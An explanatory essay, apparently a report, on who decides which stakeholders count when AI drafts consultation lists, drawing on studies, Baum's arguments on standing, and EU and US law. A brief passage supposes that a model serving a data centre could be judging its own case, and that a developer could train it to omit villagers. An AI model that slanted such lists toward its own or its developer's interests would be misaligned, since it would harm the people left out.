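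Developers largely determine what a model treats as relevant when nobody tells it otherwise. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave several models 14 choices between two patients who needed the same donated kidney. They described each patient by age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and ran all 14 choices 60 times per model. When the patients differed only in number of dependents, most people in an earlier study had chosen the patient with more. GPT-4o and two DeepSeek models also favored that patient, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favored the one with fewer.

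The dependents in this experiment, like the pickers' families, are third parties who have a lot to lose and no part in the decision. A hospital that switched models could change whether a patient's children counted in the patient's favour, probably without knowing it. The models' answers also reflected little of the disagreement among people. Across all 14 choices, people picked the less popular patient about 17 per cent of the time, while none of the eight models in that comparison did so more than about 6 per cent. These are old models, and choosing a patient is a different task from listing stakeholders. Still, the study shows that two respectable models can differ on whether a third party's interests matter.

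The deploying organisation chooses the model and can train it further. Dickerson and colleagues found that training on a small number of human decisions often brought models closer to people's choices. The organisation may also write standing instructions that the officer never sees. A template limited to "up to six key stakeholders" could keep the pickers off most lists, whatever the officer typed.

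The wording of a prompt can also have a large effect. In another part of the chip-export simulation, the agents formed 77 coalitions by default, none of which linked American and Chinese parties. When the researchers told agents to include a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 coalitions did so, and 23 of those included both governments. However, the researchers ran each setting only once, and the instruction explicitly asked for these cross-bloc partnerships.

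This doesn't contradict Park's doubts about prompting, because Park never asked a model to include a particular party. But an officer who has never thought of the pickers can't ask the model to include them, and so depends on defaults that the developer and the deployer set. Prompt writers therefore have the least control over whether the model includes the groups most likely to be left out.

This makes responsibility hard to assign. Pirozzi wants organisations to be able to trace an AI system's suggestions to the people who designed, configured or approved it, and to identify the last human responsible. In the valley, that is the officer, who may have had no control over the template. An authority that records only the officer's signature would blame the officer for somebody else's wording. Tracing the suggestion back through everyone involved is fairer, though it may end with a developer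 who never intended the omission and can't explain it.

### Can designers avoid deciding who has standing?

A developer might not want this power, and might prefer an AI that follows the values of society as a whole. According to Baum, one reason designers find this idea attractive is fairness. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on what people would want if they were as intelligent as the AI, and wrote that its programmers do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. Another reason is that some designers do not want to make ethical choices, so they leave them to society.

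Baum replies that society has no single combined view to follow, and that picking one of the many possible combinations is itself an ethical choice. Designers who want to include everyone must still decide whether "everyone" covers murderers, children, future generations and animals. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive.

Designers can also decide who has standing without meaning to. Microsoft's chatbot Tay gave standing to any Twitter user who talked to it, because it learned from those conversations, and users soon taught it obscenities. A planning authority could make the same mistake by retraining its drafting tool on the complaints it receives. The complaints would come from the farmers rather than the pickers, so each new version would serve the farmers better.

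A designer who programs in a fixed set of values does not avoid deciding who counts. In Baum's terms, whoever chooses those values is the only one with standing, and still has to decide whether future generations matter.

Conitzer and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, they argue that the theory of collective decisions can help developers train models on feedback from people who disagree. In their view, developers need to decide who should give the feedback, what form it should take and how to combine it. This accepts much of Baum's premise but makes the choice look less arbitrary, since developers can learn from existing work on representation, including citizens' assemblies. However, a better method of combining feedback can't show whether somebody who gave none should have been asked.

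One possible reply to Baum is that somebody must settle standing before the AI starts work, but it needn't be the designer. A developer could put the question to a legislature or a citizens' assembly, and the law often already specifies whom public bodies should consult. The developer would still choose which body to ask. That choice is fairly easy for a planning tool that only one country's authorities use, and it leaves the developer little discretion. The choice is much harder for a general model with users worldwide, because no single legislature represents them all.

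Deciding who counts as a stakeholder also gives others a reason to manipulate that decision. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of a later paper by Baum, who works there, warns that people could bias an AI that follows society's values by changing those values, or even by changing who belongs to society, through fertility policy or genocide. Baum doesn't consider all such influence bad, and proposes using ethics to distinguish good influence from bad and governance to act on that distinction. The risk in the valley is milder. If the drafting tool treated a large membership as a sign of importance, the angling club could sign up every angler in the region to appear more important.

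### Could an AI system be a stakeholder?

Baum thinks a sufficiently advanced AI should arguably have standing too. If so, an AI that decides who counts as a stakeholder could be deciding whether it is one itself.

In an article for Page, an association of corporate communications executives, Shahar Silbershatz, who runs the company Caliber, argues that AI is not a stakeholder. Some of these executives have begun to treat it as one because chatbots now describe and recommend companies. Silbershatz replies that stakeholders have a two-way relationship with a company and act on their opinions, as customers do when they stop buying. A chatbot produces an opinion only when someone asks for one, and an AI agent carries out somebody else's intentions. Silbershatz would treat AI as a kind of media, which companies can monitor without surveying it for opinions.

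This is reasonable advice for a public-relations department, but the definition is too narrow for a public authority. It would also exclude future residents and otters, which have no two-way dealings with the water company. Silbershatz also says that a model's opinions are unstable. A model asked about ethics first will frame its later answers in ethical terms, and it often changes its answer when told it is wrong. This seems a better argument against letting a model judge who counts as a stakeholder than against counting the model as one, because whoever sets the order of the questions could change the verdict.

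Pirozzi agrees that AI has no interests of its own, but suggests that project managers treat it as a "virtual stakeholder" because it influences plans and communicates with people. This suggestion relies on the "can affect" half of Freeman's definition, which also covers saboteurs. An authority can record what its AI tool did without listing the tool as a stakeholder alongside the pickers.

The all-affected principle gives a less certain answer, because the answer depends on what counts as an interest. If having a goal is enough, a ban on chess programs would go against a chess program's interests, but even a virus would have interests. Supporters of the principle could require the capacity for experience, such as feeling pain. An AI system would then qualify only if it were conscious, and there is no agreed test for consciousness. They could instead require the ability to form and pursue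 plans for one's own life. That might include an unfeeling AI but would exclude babies, whose interests most people think count.

Under the all-subjected principle, whether AI systems are included depends on what it takes for a law to bind something. A legislature can make almost anything a legal person, as New Zealand did with the Whanganui River. If legal personality is enough, a parliament could include AI systems whenever it chose. A stricter version also requires the ability to obey the law and recognise its authority as legitimate. That excludes the river, and an AI would qualify only if it could make genuine moral judgements, which is disputed.

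It is therefore possible to have a stake without being able to judge stakes, and vice versa. A machine that could suffer but not reason would belong on stakeholder lists, like the otters, but couldn't draft them. Another machine might draft good lists because it reasoned well about fairness, yet belong on none because, rather like the alien legislator, it had nothing to gain or lose.

Suppose the reservoir would mainly supply a data centre that runs the model drafting the list of stakeholders. If the model has interests, it is a party to the decision, and the legal rule that nobody should judge their own case counts against letting it choose the other parties. The rule can't settle whether AI systems in general should count as stakeholders, because people aren't neutral about that either. A human electorate might lose influence by admitting AI systems.

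Even if the model has no interests, the company that trained it does, and that company could have made the model less likely to mention villagers who worry about their water. Asking the model whether it has a stake wouldn't help much, since developers can train models in how to talk about themselves. The authority can deal with the data centre without a theory of machine consciousness. It wouldn't let the water company's own consultant decide which villagers count as stakeholders, and it has the same reason not to leave that decision to a model whose developer would profit from the licence.

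## Sharing the decision between AI and people

An authority that won't let an AI model choose its stakeholders can still ask the model to suggest some, and the case for doing so is strong. A regional authority makes hundreds of small decisions a year, such as where to put bus stops and what to charge for parking. It will hardly ever pay for a citizens' assembly on one of them, so the realistic alternative to an AI draft is one officer's memory. A model answers in seconds for a few pence, and its training covered far more reservoirs than any officer will ever work on. Its list can also make an unpopular group easier to bring up, because an officer who might hesitate to be the first in a meeting to mention migrant workers can point to them on the list.

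### The Empty Chair study

In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested whether a model could draw attention to people a meeting had overlooked. They got the idea from a student assembly whose delegates struggled to play their assigned characters convincingly. The title refers to a therapy technique in which an empty chair stands for an absent person.

Fulay and Roy ran their own test at a three-day assembly on how a university should meet its climate targets. The 19 delegates were students who had signed up rather than been chosen by lottery, so they already cared about the subject, and no university staff took part. Fulay and Roy thought the assembly was a good test because so many people were obviously missing.

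The delegates split into four groups for an hour and spent the first half drafting questions for a panel of experts while software transcribed the discussion. GPT-4o then used the transcript to invent three absent stakeholders, each with a name, a job, an income, a political leaning and a life story. Local business owners and the university's maintenance staff came up often. Each group chose a character and read what that person would probably object to and find missing. The facilitator could also generate a question for the panel in the character's name.

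Delegates strongly agreed that the tool had sparked discussion of missing perspectives, with an average rating of 6.16 on the study's scale. They rated its usefulness 5.61 and the AI-written questions 5.42. Two groups recommended questions about small businesses that closely followed the AI's suggestions. But delegates rejected most of the AI's questions, and complained that some were too general or repeated their own. The designers' prompt may have caused part of this problem, since it told the model to keep the questions "relatively general".

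The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of this was due to the AI. A facilitator who wrote "Who isn't here?" on a whiteboard might have had the same success. After the session, delegates also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them than they had before the assembly, but they had been talking to one another all day. Fulay and Roy didn't ask any real business owners or maintenance staff whether the characters represented them well.

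One delegate worried that the tool might "actually stifle diverse voices" by becoming a poor substitute for inviting people, and Fulay and Roy share this concern. The maintenance staff worked on the same campus, so the organisers could probably have invited one of them. An authority that can simulate a convincing fruit picker for a few pence has less reason to visit the orchards and talk to real ones, and the temptation to skip the visit will grow as the simulated characters improve.

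The prompt also limited whom the model could name. It required exactly three stakeholders, so the model could not add a fourth, however strong their claim. They had to be individuals with an age and an income, which ruled out wildlife and made it awkward to include future students. They also could not be undergraduates, which makes sense if the aim is to bring in outsiders, but students who couldn't spare three days because of a job were absent too. The prompt's examples were other members of the university and people in the surrounding area, which is roughly what the model supplied, so the small-business owners were not entirely its own idea.

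### Why a correct list may not be enough

Even if a future model's lists were always right, some people would still object to letting it decide. The villagers who would lose £150 a year fall below the £1,000 threshold in the earlier forecast. If the authority leaves them out, it must give them a reason they can dispute, and their objection must be able to change the list. They also need somebody to hold responsible. They can vote against a councillor or complain about an officer, but neither would affect a model.

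*The urban right to AI* (2026) goes further and argues that communities should have authority over the AI systems that shape their lives, including the power to change a system's objectives or withdraw permission to use it. Under this proposal, the villagers could demand that the authority stop using the drafting tool. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that technical fixes alone cannot make up for a lack of participation, independent checks and redress. It recommends paid community bodies with power over how developers test high-risk systems and when they may release them. Someone would still have to choose the members of these bodies, so the boundary problem would return, though the members would at least be people the villagers could question.

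Involving affected people may also improve the criteria for the list. Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, asked 18 people without AI training to devise their own tests for whether credit-scoring software is fair. One participant's test measured how often the software recognised good borrowers among foreign workers who had paid late in the past. An expert who checked age, gender and foreign-worker status one at a time could easily miss that group. The study shows that lay people can write usable criteria, though not that their criteria are fairer. Twelve of the 18 had already had a loan approved, so they weren't the people with most to fear from the software. The pickers might similarly tell the authority that losing the ground where they park their caravans matters as much as losing the wages, and a threshold in pounds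 would miss the loss of the ground.

The main reply is that a fair outcome matters more than who drew up the list. Suppose a picker is compensated for her lost wages because an AI put her on the list, when a careful human process would have left her out. She would surely prefer the AI's list. Formal procedures mostly help people who have the time and confidence to use them, and people already on the list find it easier to insist on a proper process.

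This is a good reply wherever people can check the outcome. If a model predicts that the river will run low in August, the authority can measure the river. But it can't measure whether £150 a year is enough to make someone a stakeholder, so what counts as a fair outcome is part of the disagreement. Objections also improve outcomes, because they are one of the few ways an authority learns about its mistakes.

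The two sides disagree most clearly when accountability makes the list worse. If officers deleted more deserving groups from AI drafts than they added, someone who cared only about outcomes would remove the officers from the process. A public authority could take the less drastic step of keeping the officers but limiting their power to delete groups.

### Can a fair process make up for a skewed meeting?

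A faulty list of stakeholders would matter less if the discussion that followed could correct it. In *AGORA*, Cho and Wu (2026) tested a similar idea with simulated public meetings about bus routes. They created 64 characters with different incomes, ages, disabilities and ways of travelling, and drew eight for each meeting. Some meetings were representative, while others over-represented a group such as affluent older car owners, retired homeowners or people who depend on buses. The characters, run by GPT-4.1-mini, criticised and voted on a route plan, and a planning agent revised it over up to eight rounds.

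In half of the simulations, a plan also had to win an average vote of at least 0.55 out of 1, leave no more than 20 per cent of travel demand unserved, and keep the differences between groups within set limits. Cho and Wu repeated each set-up ten times on two standard test networks, with 15 and 30 stops.

The make-up of the meeting had no statistically significant effect on the overall quality of the plans. The table gives results for the smaller network. For meetings, it shows the range of typical results across the eight kinds. "Unserved" includes journeys that would need more than two changes.

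| Source of the plan | Passenger cost | Operator cost | Journeys without a change | Unserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings with checks | 16.7–17.2 | 129–142 | 77–80% | 0–0.1% |
| Meetings without checks | 17.1–17.9 | 122–136 | 72–78% | 0–2.2% |
| Algorithm with all the travel data | 16.3 | 116 | 84% | 0% |
| Algorithm with half the travel data | 36.1 | 77 | 25% | 71% |

Without the checks, representative meetings tended to avoid the worst results for passengers. Meetings weighted towards people who depend on buses had the highest typical passenger cost, so giving more weight to the people most at risk didn't protect them. These differences could be due to chance. On the smaller network, the checks made the results more similar regardless of who attended. On the larger network, the checks no longer had this effect, and only 20 to 50 per cent of simulations passed them. Cho and Wu conclude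 that planners must set the limits separately for each case.

With only ten runs of each set-up, the experiment could have missed modest effects. One model also played every character, so the car owners and bus passengers may have argued more alike than real ones would. Cho and Wu present the simulation as a way to compare procedures and don't claim that it reproduces how people behave.

A bigger difference from the reservoir is that the travel data covered everybody. A bus passenger who missed the meeting still appeared in the figures, and the checks compared her journey with other people's. When an algorithm was given only a random half of the journeys, its plan failed to serve 71 per cent of demand (last row of the table). That test involved no meeting, so the comparison is indirect, but it suggests that gaps in the data can do far more damage than gaps in attendance. The pickers are missing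 from both data and attendance. Cho and Wu recommend representative groups of simulated people when an agency can't get balanced attendance, but somebody would first have to think of including a seasonal worker among the 64.

The table also partly supports the view that outcomes matter most, because the algorithm with full data beat the typical meetings on cost and direct journeys without consulting anyone. But on the larger network it left half of demand unserved, compared with 20 to 32 per cent for typical meetings with checks. Cho and Wu add that transport agencies need public hearings, reasons and records that people can challenge, so they can't judge a plan by its quality alone.

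### Comparing six arrangements

An authority can divide the work of listing stakeholders in several ways, each of which addresses a different cause of omissions. The table applies each one to the reservoir. Its entries are inferred from the evidence so far, because no experiment seems to have compared these approaches.

| Arrangement | What it repairs | Whom it would help most | Whom it could still miss |
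|---|---|---|---|
| AI may add names but not remove them | The officer's forgetfulness | Pickers, if the model suggests seasonal workers | Groups that neither the officer nor the model thinks of |
| Groups may nominate themselves | Mistakes about groups that are paying attention | Villagers | Pickers who never hear of the plan; ratepayers |
| Listed groups nominate others | The officer's lack of local knowledge | Pickers, through the farmers | Groups that nobody on the list knows or wants to mention |
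| A lottery runs alongside the list | Dependence on anybody's list | Residents with unusual needs | Pickers; wildlife; future residents |
| The authority publishes reasons for exclusions and hears appeals | Unexplained exclusions | Villagers below the threshold | People who don't know they can appeal |
| Trustees speak for voiceless groups | Silence that an invitation can't cure | Wildlife; future residents | Voiceless groups that nobody has named |

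Letting AI add names but not remove them guarantees that it won't make omissions more likely. If an officer has a 30 per cent chance of forgetting seasonal workers, as before, and a model independently leaves them out 20 per cent of the time, both will miss them 6 per cent of the time. If the model never lists them, the chance of missing them stays at 30 per cent. The guarantee holds only if the officer writes a list before seeing the AI's.

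The drawback is a longer list, which someone will want to shorten. In the *ECHO* study, people removed unions and families from the AI's list, so the authority also needs a rule for people who remove stakeholders.

Self-nomination takes few resources and respects people's own view of what affects them. In Oakland, California, residents protested against a planned surveillance system that included cameras in schools and public housing. In response, the city set up a nine-member privacy commission, at least six of whose members must live in the city. But residents could protest only because they had heard about the cameras. The villagers and the angling club would see a notice on the authority's website long before the pickers did.

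Organised interests can also exploit self-nomination. The water company could pay for a "Friends of the Reservoir" group and have it join the list. This matters little as long as listed groups only get a hearing, but it would matter a lot if officials counted the groups for and against. The authority should therefore admit groups freely and never treat their number as a vote.

Asking listed groups to nominate others, as in *StakeNet*, is probably the quickest way to find the pickers. But a farmer negotiating compensation for an orchard may not want anybody to raise the pickers' lost wages. The officer should therefore ask several groups, and then the people they name. Villagers might mention the shop where the pickers buy groceries, and the shopkeeper has no reason to keep quiet about the pickers.

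The authority could draw a dozen residents by lottery, show them the draft list and ask who is missing. This would cost less than a full assembly. The residents would know things about the region that the officer doesn't, and would have less reason to protect the project's timetable. But the lottery would almost certainly miss the pickers, for the same reasons a full assembly would.

Publishing reasons most helps people whom the authority considered and rejected. The villagers could read that it had set the threshold at £1,000 and argue that £150 is a lot to a pensioner. But the authority can't publish a reason for excluding a group it never thought of, so it should also hear appeals from people the document doesn't mention, and from others on their behalf, such as a farm workers' union. Someone other than the officer should decide these appeals. The timing of the appeal period also matters,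 because one that ran from January to March would end before the pickers arrived.

Trustees suit future residents and otters, which can't take part in a hearing. In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, Kaminski and Malgieri (2025) list possible representatives for people who have trouble speaking for themselves, including parents for children, carers for elderly people and the UN's refugee agency for refugees. They also warn against relying on a group's most privileged members. A trustee would be second best for the pickers, because they can speak for themselves.

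An AI character could help a trustee prepare, for instance by suggesting questions future residents might ask about water prices in 2060. It should not replace the trustee, who has a duty to the people they represent and can be dismissed for neglecting it, a penalty that would have no effect on an AI character.

For a decision as large and permanent as the reservoir, the authority could reasonably use all six arrangements. If it had to save money, the lottery would be the first to cut, since it costs the most and does little for the groups most likely to be missing. For a change in parking charges, an AI check, a few phone calls and an address for complaints would usually be enough.

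### What the law requires

Kaminski and Malgieri surveyed American and European rules that give affected groups a role in decisions about data and AI. They write that selecting stakeholders is an act of governance, so the law has to specify both who qualifies and which institution selects them. If government selects them, officials control who may criticise them. If the law uses a broad phrase such as "impacted groups" without specifying further, the company or agency under scrutiny usually chooses.

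Most of the rules Kaminski and Malgieri found encourage consultation without requiring it, with phrases such as "may involve" or "where appropriate". Washington State and Colorado are stricter about facial recognition. A state agency that wants to use it must hold at least three community meetings and consider what people say. But Kaminski and Malgieri know of no law that obliges a company or agency to adopt stakeholders' recommendations, and they expect people who see that nothing changes to stop taking part.

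Colorado's law is also one of the few to define the affected groups in detail. A community counts as "disproportionately impacted" if more than 40 per cent of households in its census area have low incomes, belong to a minority or spend too much of their income on housing. State agencies can add others, for example because of a history of racism. A definition like this usefully limits an official's discretion, but it would probably miss the pickers. Even if a census counted them, the farmers and villagers around them might keep the area below 40 per cent.

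Some proposals resemble the published reasons in the table. Draft Californian rules from November 2024 would have made businesses explain why they had not consulted outsiders about certain risky uses of AI. A federal bill from 2022 would have made companies record which stakeholder recommendations they rejected, and why. Kaminski and Malgieri favour such duties where lawmakers won't make consultation compulsory. They also suggest public funding for participants and letting affected groups help write the guidance on choosing stakeholders.

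Kaminski and Malgieri's boldest suggestion is to let affected groups veto a technology. They recognize that better-resourced groups could use such powers at the expense of vulnerable ones. In the valley, a veto over the project itself would let twelve farmers with lawyers block water for 400,000 households. A veto over the drafting tool would be less risky, since the officer could still write the list by hand. They also propose a milder rule under which enough objections would trigger closer scrutiny by a regulator.

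The European Union's AI Act comes closer to requiring a stakeholder list. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, certain organisations must assess how a high-risk AI system could affect people's fundamental rights before they use it. They must name the categories of people and groups that its use is likely to affect and describe the specific risks of harm to them. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. AI used in critical infrastructure, including safety systems for the water supply, is exempt.

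None of these organisations has to comply yet. High-risk rules of this kind were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the amendment came into force on 27 July 2026.

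Article 27 would do little for the fruit pickers even if the valley were in the EU. It covers people affected by the use of an AI system, and the reservoir is not an AI system. The officer's drafting tool affects the people it leaves out, but it doesn't clearly fall into any of the AI Act's high-risk categories, which cover uses such as hiring, policing and border control. Kaminski and Malgieri point out that where the article applies, organisations may involve the affected groups in the assessment but don't have to. An organisation could also ask a language model to list the affected groups, and the list would then omit any groups the model overlooks.

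### What companies do

Companies' habits suggest how much they consult stakeholders when they don't have to. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) surveyed 130 people who build AI systems and interviewed ten of them. The survey asked each person about one system they had worked on, which should produce more honest answers than asking about good practice in general.

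| Group | Said the system affected this group | Involved this group |
|---|---|---|
| The general public | 28% | 4% |
| Affected people who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |

At most one in seven practitioners who thought their system affected the public had involved the public. The survey found no evidence that practitioners were more likely to involve either group when they expected the system to affect it. By contrast, 58 per cent had involved typical users. Practitioners most often said that the development team decided whom to involve (44 per cent), followed by senior executives and the legal department (35 per cent each). Only 14 per cent named someone responsible for ethics.

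The interviews help explain the pattern. Eight of the ten interviewees said that stakeholders' input could conflict with the company's commercial interests. One described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want". The same person had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but the managers were interested only in the possible bad press. Most companies also consulted outsiders late, when their input could still change the design of a screen but not the purpose of the system.

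Kallina and colleagues recruited most of their respondents through an online research platform, so the percentages may not hold for the whole industry, and a planning authority has different incentives from a software company. Still, more than a quarter of respondents said their system affected the public, yet hardly any involved it. A duty to publish reasons might have changed that, but a model that suggested more stakeholders would not have, because these practitioners already knew the public was affected.
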